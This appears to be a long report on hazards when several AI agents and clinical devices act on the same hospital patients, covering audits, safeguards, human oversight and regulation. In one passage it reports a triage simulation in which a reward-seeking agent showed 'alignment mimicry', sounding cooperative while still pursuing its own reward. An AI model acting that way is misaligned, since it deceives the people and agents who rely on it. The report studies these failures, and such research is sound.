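One agent correctly found that the ventricles were enlarged, but the team's procedure discarded the finding. In a real hospital, this could delay urgent treatment.

Always deferring to the radiology agent would not solve the problem. In a discussion of a pelvic scan, the coordinating agent sided with the radiology agent against two others, and the audit counted this as a failure too, because the coordinator had relied on the radiology agent's title without rechecking the image.

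The specialist titles also make the agents seem more independent than they are. Another team had to explain why a baby who was well at birth became ill after starting baby food. The pediatrics, genetics and neonatology agents, all running on the same model, Qwen-3, blamed an inability to digest the milk sugar galactose, reasoning that baby food had introduced lactose. But the baby had tolerated feeding from birth, and the correct diagnosis was an intolerance of fructose, the sugar in fruit. The coordinating agent cited the agreement of "all three specialists" in support of the wrong diagnosis.

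### How reliable are the rates?

Clinicians reviewed 200 steps that the auditor had flagged as failures and 200 that it had passed. They rejected 48 of the flags, about a quarter, as false alarms and found six failures that the auditor had missed. Counting failures by case makes the problem worse, because a single false alarm in a long discussion marks the whole case as a failure.

The highest rate, 98.4% for repetition, is less alarming than it looks. The auditor found repetition in 87% of individual checks, and at that rate two independent checks would find it at least once in 98% of cases. Repeating a correct answer is also harmless. But the finding does show that a second agent's agreement seldom adds evidence.

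Zhu and colleagues report that reliance on titles grows during a discussion, from 35% at the first summary to 69% at the third. The 35% figure comes from 4,802 summaries, but the 69% figure comes from only 96 because most discussions ended before a third summary. Teams generally continue when their agents disagree, so those 96 summaries come from unusually disputed cases, where reliance on titles may have been common from the start. Comparing the first and third summaries of the same cases would show whether reliance grows.

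Gemini-3-Flash was both the auditor and one of the models tested. As auditor, it flagged false observations in 3.6% of its own first readings of images and 21.9% of GLM-4.6V's. Yet the two models, working alone, answered almost the same share of image questions correctly (82% and 83%). The auditor won't flag an error if it misreads the image in the same way as the agent, so the study is weak evidence about which model misreads images least.

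### Did the teams give worse answers?

The study also compares each team with a single copy of the same model on the same questions. The team did better in 57 of 144 comparisons, equally well in 17 and worse in 70. Five of the six team designs averaged within one percentage point of the single model. The sixth, HealthcareAgent, averaged 3.5 points lower, even though it includes extra agents that check for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors.

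Teams did best where the single model was weak:

| Single model's score | Team better | Equal | Team worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| Below 70% | 27 | 5 | 10 |

This pattern is probably partly due to chance, because each score comes from about 100 questions and a model that got lucky on them will look hard to beat. But a real effect is also plausible. When the first answer is nearly always right, discussion has few errors to correct and can still introduce new ones.

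Newer models may reduce some failures more than others. In text questions, the auditor found false observations in 6.5% of first readings by Qwen-3, a small model, but in only 0.5% by GPT-5.2. Repetition at the first review differed much less, at 89% for Qwen-3 and 80% for GPT-5.2. If models released in 2026 follow the same pattern, they will misread fewer cases, but their discussions will still add little. No one appears to have repeated the audit on those models.

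### Recommendations that no agent made alone

Aman Sharma, an AI researcher in California, looked for a more specific effect in a 2026 preprint on the Authorea server. According to The Pioneer's *AI teams in hospitals may turn risky, says study*, the experiment included nearly 4,800 trials and about 97,000 interactions. It used models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and an open-weights research model, which anyone can download. The newspaper does not name the versions.

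In 30 to 56% of cases, language-model agents working together produced clinical recommendations that they did not produce alone. AI evaluators marked 70 to 87% of these additions as dangerous. Sharma calls this "Emergent Misinformation Genesis". If the figures are right, such teams often produce dangerous recommendations that the agents would not produce alone.

Random variation could account for part of the effect. A language model that answers the same question twice may recommend something new the second time, even without interacting with another agent. To isolate the effect of working together, an experiment has to let each agent answer alone as many times as the team's members speak, and count how often something new appears. If that happened in 25% of cases, a rate of 30% for teams would show little effect from working together, while 56% would still show a large one.

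The Pioneer does not mention clinicians checking a sample of the AI evaluators' verdicts. This matters because clinicians rejected about a quarter of the flags in MedAgentAudit, and language models gave new radiotherapy failures much higher risk scores than experts had given theirs. A new recommendation may also be an improvement, for example when one agent has data on the patient's kidney function and another has information on which drug depends on it.

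The strongest evidence is probably the 74 critical drug interactions, which included duplicate prescriptions for blood thinners and painkillers. A pharmacist can check these against a reference book without relying on an AI evaluator's opinion. Duplicate prescriptions could easily arise if two agents each chose a reasonable blood thinner and the final plan included both.

Even at the lowest rates, about 1,440 of the 4,800 trials (30%) contained a new recommendation, and the evaluators would have marked about 1,000 additions as dangerous. The 74 drug interactions make up at most 7% of those. Clinicians would have to judge whether the other 93% deserve the label.

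### Four outlooks on triage

Agents can also disagree about their goals. Hung et al. simulated triage after a disaster with more casualties than staff could treat at once. Four agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and each had a different ethical outlook. The utilitarian agent aimed for the greatest overall benefit, the deontological one followed moral duties, the libertarian one prioritized individual freedom, and the last sought reward. They deliberated for five rounds and were prompted to justify their choices, reflect and look for consensus.

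At first the agents kept to their assigned outlooks. In later rounds their positions shifted, and the group became unstable. The reward-seeking agent adopted a cooperative tone, but its proposals still served its reward and its justifications were inconsistent. Hung et al. call this "alignment mimicry" and report that they did not see it when they evaluated agents individually.

The researchers ran every session by hand and describe the behaviour without giving rates, so the simulation shows that such a shift can happen but not how often. It is also hard to tell whether the other agents caused the shift, because an agent that reconsiders its own answer five times may change position too. Only a comparison with agents reconsidering alone would separate the effect of the other agents from that of repeated reconsideration.

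Hung et al. conclude that aligning each agent individually is not enough to make a group behave ethically. Their simulation supports this only weakly, because they instructed one of the four agents to seek reward. The simulation better models a negotiation between agent owners with different goals, such as a clinic and an insurer.

In 2026, Anthropic tested the conclusion more directly, using groups of agents that shared a goal and had each been through alignment training. The groups found more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents did. Given both results, it is unsafe to assume that a group will keep to its members' values. Neither result provides a rate that a hospital could use for triage.

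### One false statement among honest agents

An error can spread even when no agent is malicious. Researchers at Mount Sinai inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real discharge summaries, the notes hospitals write when patients go home. In an example from HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet was advised to drink cold milk. The team tested nine models with more than a million prompts. According to AARC's *Don’t Believe Everything Medical AI Tells You*, GPT-4o was the most accurate but still accepted more than 10% of the fabricated statements, while others accepted more than half.

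These figures are for one agent reading one note. A second agent would catch some of the false statements only if it did not accept the same ones as the first.

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when agents discuss a question and some of them have read a false passage. No agent was instructed to deceive. The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, and asked questions about common sense, general knowledge and moral judgment, not medicine. They gave the passage to none, one, two or all of three agents. To isolate the effect of discussion, they compared each discussion with a vote among three separate answers from the same model with the same exposure to the passage.

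A relevant false passage reduced a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages usually lowered it by at most six points, so the larger drop came from the false content rather than the extra reading.

With one misinformed agent in three, discussion was never significantly better than voting, and on the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models. The team appeared safe because two of its agents had not read the passage. With two or three misinformed agents, discussion often did better than voting, by up to 24 points. Llama-3.3 benefited less consistently, and on common-sense questions discussion did worse than voting for this model.

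The misinformed agent had more influence because it disagreed more often, not because it was more persuasive. Agents that disagreed with it switched to its answer no more often than they switched to any other dissenter's. Its position in the speaking order also affected its influence.

In a hospital, it matters whether the agents share a source. If a note-taking program wrongly lists a drug as current and three agents all read that list, a vote among them offers little protection. Discussion might help somewhat, but giving one agent access to the pharmacy's record would add evidence that the others lack.

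A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points with voting and caused no significant loss when the passage was true. The debates used only passages that two other models had judged to support the wrong answer, so both the damage and the recovery are probably larger than with ordinary mistakes.

### When several agents do better

Teams clearly did better in some experiments. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three doctor agents different models from 2025 (o4-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4.5-Sonnet). On two sets of diagnostic cases, the mixed teams consistently outperformed teams that used one maker's model. They found correct diagnoses that single models and single-maker teams had missed.

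If three models each miss 30% of diagnoses and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same diagnosis only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If they all miss the same diagnoses, using three models still leaves 30% missed. Real models fall between these two cases. The team also has to recognize the right diagnosis once an agent has proposed it, which it failed to do in the case of the enlarged ventricles.

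A team can also help by dividing the work. Mount Sinai's *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care* describes a test in which one agent, the orchestrator, assigned each task (finding information, extracting data or calculating doses) to a specialized agent. With five tasks at once, the team was right 91% of the time and a single agent 73%. With 80 tasks, the team's accuracy fell to 65% and the single agent's to 17%. Most of the advantage probably came from giving each agent less to handle. The agents did not have to agree on an answer, so false consensus had little chance to develop. But under the heaviest load the team still got about a third of the answers wrong, which would be unacceptable for drug doses.

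Communication seems to contribute less than diversity or division of labour. *Inter-Agent Information Sharing in Multi-Agent Medical Diagnosis* (Shao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) varied how much information diagnostic agents shared. Sharing changed some intermediate results but produced no statistically supported gain in the final diagnosis. Diversity doesn't always help either. *Occam’s Razor in AI-assisted complex diagnosis* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding mid-range models to a strong one made its reasoning worse, and it recommends a single robust model for clinics with few resources.

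These results are fairly consistent. A team is more likely to help if its members are about equally good and make different mistakes, or if they work on separate tasks. It is more likely to do harm if copies of one model discuss the same question, or if weaker members can outvote a stronger one. Studies that found a benefit often tested different arrangements from those that found a danger, so averaging their results would not help a hospital choose an arrangement.

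The experiments have a larger gap for hospitals that use several makers' products, because even the mixed team had one designer, who gave all three agents the same case and goal. The agent that stops a heart drug and the one that renews it have different owners and jobs, and never exchange information about the patient. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their audit excludes agents that order tests or work inside health records. An experiment closer to the potassium case would give two such agents a simulated record and patient, and count how often one undoes the other's work.

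### What can a clean test prove?

Suppose a hospital runs that experiment and nothing goes wrong. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a hospital that gives 100,000 treatments a year would have 100 failures a year. To lower the limit to one failure a year, it would need 300,000 clean runs.

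Stress testing, in which the analyst deliberately creates the dangerous condition, can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose Agent A mislabels one fracture in 500. In 3,000 ordinary runs, Agents B and C would receive a wrong label only about six times, too few to show much about how they handle one. If the hospital inserts a wrong label in all 3,000 runs and every patient still gets timely care, the failure rate after a wrong label is at most about 1 in 1,000. The failure rate from this cause across all fractures is then at most about 1 in 500,000 (1/500 × 1/1,000). Ordinary testing would need 1.5 million runs without a failure to show the same.

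The gain depends on knowing how often the trigger occurs and on inserting errors that resemble real ones. An agent might reject an absurd label but accept a plausible one. The result also applies only to the trigger the analyst chose, so a test with wrong labels doesn't show what happens when labels are late or patients are mixed up. Written scenarios and STPA tables are useful as lists of conditions to test.

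A hospital can also overestimate how much evidence its runs provide. If it repeats 30 patient cases 100 times each, the 3,000 runs still cover only 30 cases. The repeats show how much the agents' answers vary on the same case, but even if all 30 cases are safe, up to about one in ten kinds of case (3/30) could still be dangerous.

Developers' own tests provide little evidence about how groups of agents behave. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) found very few group tests in system cards, the documents developers publish about their models' abilities and risks. It also notes that tests of a single agent cannot predict how a larger group will develop. A hospital that runs its own tests has to repeat them whenever a developer updates one of the models, because the earlier results apply to a combination no longer in use.

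## Which safeguards follow from the findings, and do they work?

Once a hospital knows that two systems are dangerous together, it has to choose a safeguard. Safety engineers usually prefer safeguards that don't depend on a person or program reacting correctly at the moment of danger. By that standard, the best choice is to remove the interaction, then to constrain it by design, then to detect it in time, and last to rely on a person to catch it. The potassium case, in which one program stops a heart drug and another renews it, offers an example of each:

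| Safeguard | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the interaction | The renewal agent no longer handles the drug. | Nothing at the moment of danger |
| Constrain it | Pharmacy software blocks any drug that has an instruction to stop. | The instruction reaching the pharmacy |
| Detect it | A nightly check compares renewals with instructions to stop. | An alert before the patient takes the tablets |
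| Rely on a person | A doctor approves each renewal. | A doctor with the blood result and the time to read it |

### Removing the interaction

Removing a link between agents does little harm if the link serves no purpose. If Agents B and C don't benefit from each other's decisions about the patient with a fracture, the hospital can disconnect them. Removing something useful, such as the renewal agent, is harder to justify, because without it some patients who can't get an appointment will run out of a drug that protects their hearts.

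A hospital that keeps a connection can still limit how far a failure spreads. In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2024) uses the term "failure isolators" for features that do this. The study draws on 40 interviews, held between August 2019 and August 2021, with 35 people who worked on clinical AI in England. Seventeen were regulators or standard-setters, and the rest included seven developers, six clinicians and three managers.

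They feared failure cascades, in which a problem spreads through a system of care too quickly for anyone to step in. Their main example was an outage. A clinic that uses a product to get scan results in seconds, while the patient is still in the room, may reorganize its whole service around that speed. If the product fails or its maker closes, the clinic can't easily switch to another, and it may no longer have staff who can do the work.

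The interviewees wanted each AI system to have a narrow function that staff could audit regularly, and they wanted hospitals to keep people and simple procedures ready to take over. One clinician suggested continually auditing 10% of images. That would be weak protection against misread fractures, because if Agent A produces eight dangerous labels a year, a random 10% audit has only a 57% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9⁸).

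The interviews recorded what informed people worried about, but didn't test whether isolators work. The outage the interviewees described is also easier to notice than a wrong label that looks normal.

### Coordinating a tourniquet with an infusion pump

A supervisory algorithm constrains the interaction between devices by controlling when each one can act. Snider, Vega and colleagues (2022), in *Supervisory Algorithm for Autonomous Hemodynamic Management Systems*, built one for wounded soldiers. It coordinates a self-tightening tourniquet on a bleeding limb with a resuscitation controller that infuses fluid to raise blood pressure. The order matters because raising the pressure while the wound is open makes it bleed faster.

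The algorithm follows these rules:

1. Start the tourniquet and wait until it confirms that the bleeding has stopped.
2. Start the resuscitation controller and wait until blood pressure reaches its target, about 95 mmHg.
3. Every 15 seconds after that, check whether the tourniquet is loose and whether mean blood pressure is below 85 mmHg.
4. Restart whichever device the patient needs, or both at once.

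It treats the tourniquet as loose if the air pressure in the cuff starts to pulsate or drops by more than a third.

The researchers tested the algorithm on a workbench with pumps, water and a silicone arm, running five scenarios three times each. In the hardest scenario, the tourniquet came loose while the simulated patient was also bleeding internally at 240 ml a minute. The algorithm tightened the tourniquet, restarted the infusion and brought the pressure back to 95 mmHg. However, a water circuit is a poor model of a patient, and 15 successful runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/15)).

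The resuscitation controller could also hide bleeding. It identifies possible bleeding when pressure takes twice as long to rise as predicted. In separate tests with bleeding of 120 ml a minute, it had difficulty detecting the loss until near the end of two of the three runs. At that rate, a patient would lose five litres, roughly an adult's whole blood volume, in 42 minutes.

These two devices rarely conflict, because once the tourniquet is tight, both help maintain blood pressure. But a fluid device and a ventilator may have conflicting goals, in which case a supervisor needs a rule for which goal takes priority. Snider and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are still unclear for complex patients.

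### Keeping doses inside a safe set

A control barrier function provides one such rule. It restricts the controller to doses that keep the patient's state inside a safe set, even if the patient then misses a treatment target. Yin and colleagues applied this to their fluid and sedation devices, defining the safe set by limits on cardiac output (at most 7 litres per minute) and vascular resistance. Before this, the two devices together had pushed 50 of 100 virtual patients outside those limits.

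Stopping the pumps at the limit would be too late, because fluid and drugs already in the body continue to act. The program therefore restricts how quickly the patient may approach the limit. For cardiac output, let h be the remaining margin, which is 7 minus the current output. In simplified form, the rule is:

rate of increase of 1/h ≤ k × h

Output may rise by at most k × h³ per minute, where h is the margin and k is a constant the designer chooses. The permitted rate falls as the margin shrinks, because 1/h then rises more steeply. If k is 0.1, a patient's output may rise by 0.8 litres per minute each minute when it is 5, by 0.1 when it is 6, and by about 0.01 when it is 6.5. The published version has an extra term, partly because propofol affects the circulation less directly than fluid does.

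Each device still calculates its own dose. The program passes both doses on unchanged if they satisfy the rules for output and resistance. Otherwise, it gives the permitted doses closest to the ones requested.

This kept 39 of the 50 endangered patients within the limits. The other 11 went slightly outside them because the program's model did not match those patients well enough. As a modest tradeoff, blood pressure in the endangered group typically ended 5 mmHg below target, and the sedation score was about one point off. Patients who had been safe without the program still ended very close to their targets.

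### What a hospital may lack

Both designs require access that a hospital using devices from different makers may not have. Snider's team had developed both the tourniquet and the controller, and they modified the tourniquet to report a loose cuff. The barrier program is easier to add because it doesn't require information about how each device calculates a dose. But it has to be placed between each device and its pump, and a sealed commercial product may have no place to insert it.

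The barrier program also needs a good model of the patient, because it has to estimate cardiac output and resistance from blood pressure and the sedation score. Controlling a third treatment would also help. *De-conflicting management of fluid resuscitation and intravenous medication infusion* reports that adding a drug that narrows blood vessels gave the controller more flexibility. In a hospital, this might require access to a pump from a third manufacturer.

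A simpler constraint for language-model agents is a fixed list of permitted actions. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes an agent that chooses only from predefined options and records the evidence behind each choice, though its developers have tested it only on past cases. Each list restricts only one agent. The sepsis agent's list could include fluid and the heart-failure agent's list could include a diuretic, so the hospital would still need a rule about giving a patient both.

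### Where to intercept an error

If a hospital can't remove or constrain an interaction, it has to catch the problem on its way to the patient. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, divide that path into five stages, with a checkpoint at each. Here the stages are applied to the potassium case:

| Stage | What happens | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream vulnerability | The renewal program does not receive instructions to stop a drug. | Compare the data it receives with the data the decision requires. |
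| AI behaviour | The program approves the renewal. | Make it refuse when recent blood results are missing. |
| Human response | A pharmacist accepts the renewal. | Test whether staff notice a planted unsafe renewal. |
| Effect on care | The patient receives 90 days' supply. | Count drugs dispensed despite an instruction to stop. |
| Harm | High potassium disturbs the heart's rhythm. | Report the incident, naming both programs and their versions. |

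The model follows one AI output at a time, but when two products act on the same patient, a treatment that one changes can become part of the other's input. The proposed incident report includes the product, its version and the user's response, but not other AI systems acting on the patient, so a hospital would need to add an entry for them. Nobody has yet tested whether the checkpoints reduce harm.

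Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in 16 Kenyan clinics that shows why each stage should be measured separately. Reviewers found actively harmful advice from a language model in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes, so clinicians kept out only 42%. In a later trial of 9,691 patients, however, the system made no significant difference to treatment failure, and the researchers linked no serious adverse events to it. Harmful advice in a note often does no damage by itself, but a second program that reads the note may act on it.

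### Programs that check other programs

A second AI system can check the first, but it may make the same mistakes. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions* (2026), researchers inserted errors into an agent's actions in a simulated health record and asked language models, acting as judges, to find them. Combining six judges raised a score for distinguishing unsafe actions from correct ones only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. The researchers recommend giving judges the record system's responses, not just the agent's account, and adding simple rules to detect missing steps.

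A checking agent's instructions can matter as much as its ability. In *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record*, Rodriguez-Nava, Keyes and colleagues (2026) had one agent at Stanford judge whether blood culture orders were appropriate and a second agent review its work. When they told the second agent that the first might be prone to error, it overruled nearly every decision. With neutral instructions, the pair recognized 77% of appropriate orders but only 36% of inappropriate ones, which averages to little better than chance. The test covered 67 orders and used small models from 2024, so newer agents may do much better.

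A checker can also hide doubtful predictions from clinicians. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that hiding them reduced the harm from overreliance on AI but increased the number of missed cases. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* reports that clinicians and AI performed better together, but the clinicians were simulated. In a chain of agents, hiding a prediction could create a new hazard if Agent B reads the missing prediction as "no fracture".

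### Does human approval work?

The last safeguard is usually a clinician. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before anyone acts on it.

Clinicians are fairly good at catching obvious errors. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) showed 38 doctors dose recommendations from an AI in a simulated ward. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. But the unsafe doses were extreme, there was no time pressure, and the doctors had chosen their own doses before seeing the AI's.

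The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe doses. If only one dose in 100 were unsafe, doctors who behaved this way would stop about 295 of every 1,000 doses, and only eight of those would be unsafe. With so many false alarms, they would probably begin to intervene less.

Plausible errors are harder to catch. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour AI course. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, while those who received wrong advice in three of the cases averaged 73.3%. If the wrong advice affected only those three cases, scores on them were about 23 points lower.

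Doctors may also approve errors without noticing them. According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-written replies to patients in a simulation. They sent 35 to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error.

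Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammography experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82% of images correctly when the supposed AI was right, but 46% when it was wrong. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a study in which doctors' accuracy held steady despite wrong advice with a convincing explanation, while laypeople's fell by about 21%. Patients who rely on their own agents may therefore need more protection than doctors.

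Some aids seem to help doctors review AI recommendations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 72 doctors in which half the AI's recommendations contained serious errors. One group also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A clearer display alone may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a non-clinical study, a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

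Duke Health's *Comment* summarizes four conditions for real oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Interactions make the first condition especially hard to meet. The sepsis agent's fluid order and the heart-failure agent's diuretic order can each look reasonable to a doctor who sees only one of them, so an approval screen would have to show each order alongside the other agents' recent actions. None of these experiments included orders that were reasonable separately but dangerous together, so their catch rates may overstate how often dangerous interactions would be caught.

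Published studies also do not show whether clinicians catch mistakes in AI-written notes, according to *From authoring to editing*. Other programs may later read these notes, so a missed mistake could pass to them through the health record.

### Does a supervisor add hazards of its own?

A supervisor is another system that acts on the patient's care, so it can create interactions too. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) measured what happened after clinical agents made an error and received no response, a bare rejection or a structured correction. The ranges cover three sets of cases:

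| Response | Original error resolved | New potentially unsafe problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 16% |
| Bare rejection | 16–32% | 16–25% |
| Structured correction | 67–79% | 28–33% |

Rejecting the agent's work without explanation was hardly better than doing nothing. For every 100 errors, structured corrections resolved about 50 more than no response did, but they were also followed by about 15 more new problems. Reviewers judged that only 9% of the corrections themselves introduced a risk, so many of the new problems probably arose when the agent changed its plan. A correction is still worthwhile if the original error was serious, but the hospital also has to check the new plan.

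The barrier program had a similar side effect. When it reduced the doses, blood pressure and sedation could drift unpredictably, because the two devices were still set to targets they could not safely reach. Yin and colleagues therefore added a component that sets easier intermediate targets and returns to the previous one if the next would require unsafe doses.

A supervisor can still reduce the work of analysis. If four products that affect a patient's fluid balance must send all their orders through one supervisor, the hospital can concentrate on four links instead of six pairs. If the products can also act directly, it has to examine both the links and the pairs, ten in all. The supervisor also becomes a single point weakness, because one fault in it can affect every product it controls.

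The hospital can add the supervisor to its STPA diagram and ask when each of the supervisor's commands would be unsafe. For example, a barrier program might withhold fluid because it has overestimated the patient's cardiac output.

The same analysis should cover the people who rely on the supervising program. Suppose the program misses 20% of unsafe orders and a doctor working alone misses 17%. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 3.4% of unsafe orders. If the doctor approves everything the program has passed, both will miss 20%. To find out which figure is closer to the truth, the hospital has to test doctors on unsafe orders that the program has already passed.

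## Who must analyse hazards that arise between different makers' products?

When two products come from different makers, testing how they interact may be nobody's job. The makers of a sepsis agent and a heart-failure agent can each analyse their own product, but the combination exists only in a hospital that has bought both. That hospital may not know how either product reaches its decisions.

The United States, England and the European Union all place duties on makers, but they differ in how much they ask of hospitals. None of them clearly requires anyone to compare two products whose makers never meant them to work together.

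### What makers have to consider

ISO 14971 requires device makers to consider reasonably foreseeable combinations of events that could expose a patient to harm. A second product therefore belongs in a maker's analysis if the maker can foresee it. The standard does not require the maker to find out which other products a particular hospital owns.

American advice on closed-loop devices is more specific. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends that a maker's risk analysis cover the patient's response to other treatments, including other closed-loop devices, under normal and worst-case conditions. It also recommends considering a treatment's side effects, such as the fall in blood pressure that anaesthetics cause. That fall drives the cycle between the simulated fluid and propofol devices, so a maker of either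 device who followed the advice would have reason to study the cycle.

The guidance is not binding, however. American makers must manage the risks of their devices, but they may do so in other ways. The FDA also gives no specific recommendations on machine learning in the guidance, and only advises makers who use the technology to discuss their plans with the agency. A revised quality rule took effect on 2 February 2026, but the FDA considers its requirements substantially similar to the old ones, so it probably changes little for interactions between products.

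The FDA's *Design Considerations and Pre-market Submission Recommendations for Interoperable Medical Devices* (2017) covers devices that exchange information with other products. In one of its examples, a device sends a patient's weight in kilograms to another that expects pounds. For a 70-kilogram patient, the second device would read the weight as 70 pounds and calculate a dose for someone who weighs about 32 kilograms.

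In this guidance, the FDA calls interoperability a "shared risk among stakeholders" and accepts that a maker cannot be responsible for every use outside the purpose of its interface. If safe use depends on a precaution by someone else, such as the installer, the maker should state this in its submission to the agency. This is useful because it puts in writing a request that might otherwise have remained an unstated assumption. But the guidance deals with information that passes over a connection, so it does not cover two agents that affect each other only through a patient's blood volume.

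### England's two standards

England has one standard for makers of health software, DCB0129, and another for the organisations that use it, DCB0160. A maker must run a risk management process, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the maker then gives its findings, including a hazard analysis, to the organisation that wants the product, such as a hospital. The hospital assesses the risks of using the product in its own setting and keeps its own hazard log, which lists each hazard with its causes and controls.

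This arrangement puts both makers' analyses in one place, where a clinical safety officer could compare them. But hospitals usually apply the standard to one system at a time. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports on 11 focus groups about the standards, held between January and July 2025 with makers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups identified gaps, and "complex system interactions" was among them. They also considered enforcement too weak.

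The law requires health bodies only to "have regard to" the two standards, meaning to take them into account. Parliament replaced this with a duty to comply from July 2025, and from February 2026 allowed that duty to cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use the new powers in future revisions of the standards, so the weaker duty still applies to the current versions, which date from 2018. A consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026.

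NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) extended DCB0160 to medical devices, but HTN, a health technology news site, reports that the consultation includes a question about whether the standards should apply to devices at all. If NHS England removed devices, the gap could widen, because a hospital might log the hazards of its record software but not those of a pump that receives orders from it.

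A wider reform is also under way. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare received 761 responses to its call for evidence, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, published the commission's final report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), on 10 September. HTN says the report's "shared-responsibility model" covers healthcare providers, professionals and regulators as well as makers. The government has accepted all 44 recommendations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

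Sharing responsibility will help with interactions only if the new rules also say who must start a joint analysis. Otherwise each party can reasonably expect another to do it.

### European and international rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation mentions closed-loop systems only once, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers. It puts them in class III, the highest risk class, but sets no safety requirements specifically for them. Its general requirements for software include reducing the risks that follow from a single fault. This requirement does not address the conflict between the sepsis and heart-failure agents, which occurs when neither has a fault.

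Another general requirement comes closer to covering these hazards. If a maker intends a device to be used with other equipment, the whole combination has to be safe. A company that sold a fluid device and a sedation device as a pair would have to analyse the pair. Two companies that sold them separately, without intending them to be used together, would not have this duty even if many hospitals used both.

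Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to monitor it after sale and, "where relevant", to analyse its interaction with other AI systems. Class III devices that use AI count as high-risk. But the analysis would come too late to protect the first patients, and the maker would depend partly on hospitals for the data.

Medical device makers also did not have to carry out the Article 72 analysis in 2026. The Act as passed in 2024 set the duty to start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the start to August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through the device rules instead.

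The most relevant international standard for hospitals is IEC 80001-1, which covers managing the risks of connecting medical devices and health software to an organisation's IT systems. It is written for the organisation that runs those systems, so a hospital that followed it would consider how a new agent affects the systems already in place. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

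### Two agents under American and English rules

Suppose first that an American hospital buys both the sepsis agent, which orders fluid, and the heart-failure agent, which orders a diuretic. US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but only if a health professional can review the basis for its advice, so agents that place orders without a professional's approval would probably not qualify.

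The sepsis agent's maker follows the FDA's advice and lists the treatments the agent's patients are likely to receive. Many older patients take diuretics, so the maker tests the agent on simulated patients who have had a fixed dose. In the hospital, however, a program adjusts the diuretic whenever a patient's weight rises, even when the sepsis agent's own fluid caused the rise, and a test with a fixed dose cannot reproduce that cycle.

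The maker might also argue that the closed-loop guidance does not apply, because the FDA defines a closed-loop device as one that adjusts treatment automatically, and here a nurse sets up each infusion. The interoperability guidance covers each agent's link to the health record, but not the effect of one agent on the other. Both documents are addressed to makers, so neither covers what the hospital should do when it installs the second agent. Under the federal device rules, the hospital's first clear duty is to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused, and nobody is clearly obliged to notice the conflict before such harm occurs.

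In England, the hospital would receive a hazard analysis from each maker. With invented entries, they might include these lines:

| Product | Hazard | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis agent | Too much fluid in a patient with heart failure | Clinicians watch weight and oxygen level and give a diuretic if needed. |
| Heart-failure agent | Low blood pressure after a diuretic | Clinicians watch blood pressure and give fluid if needed. |

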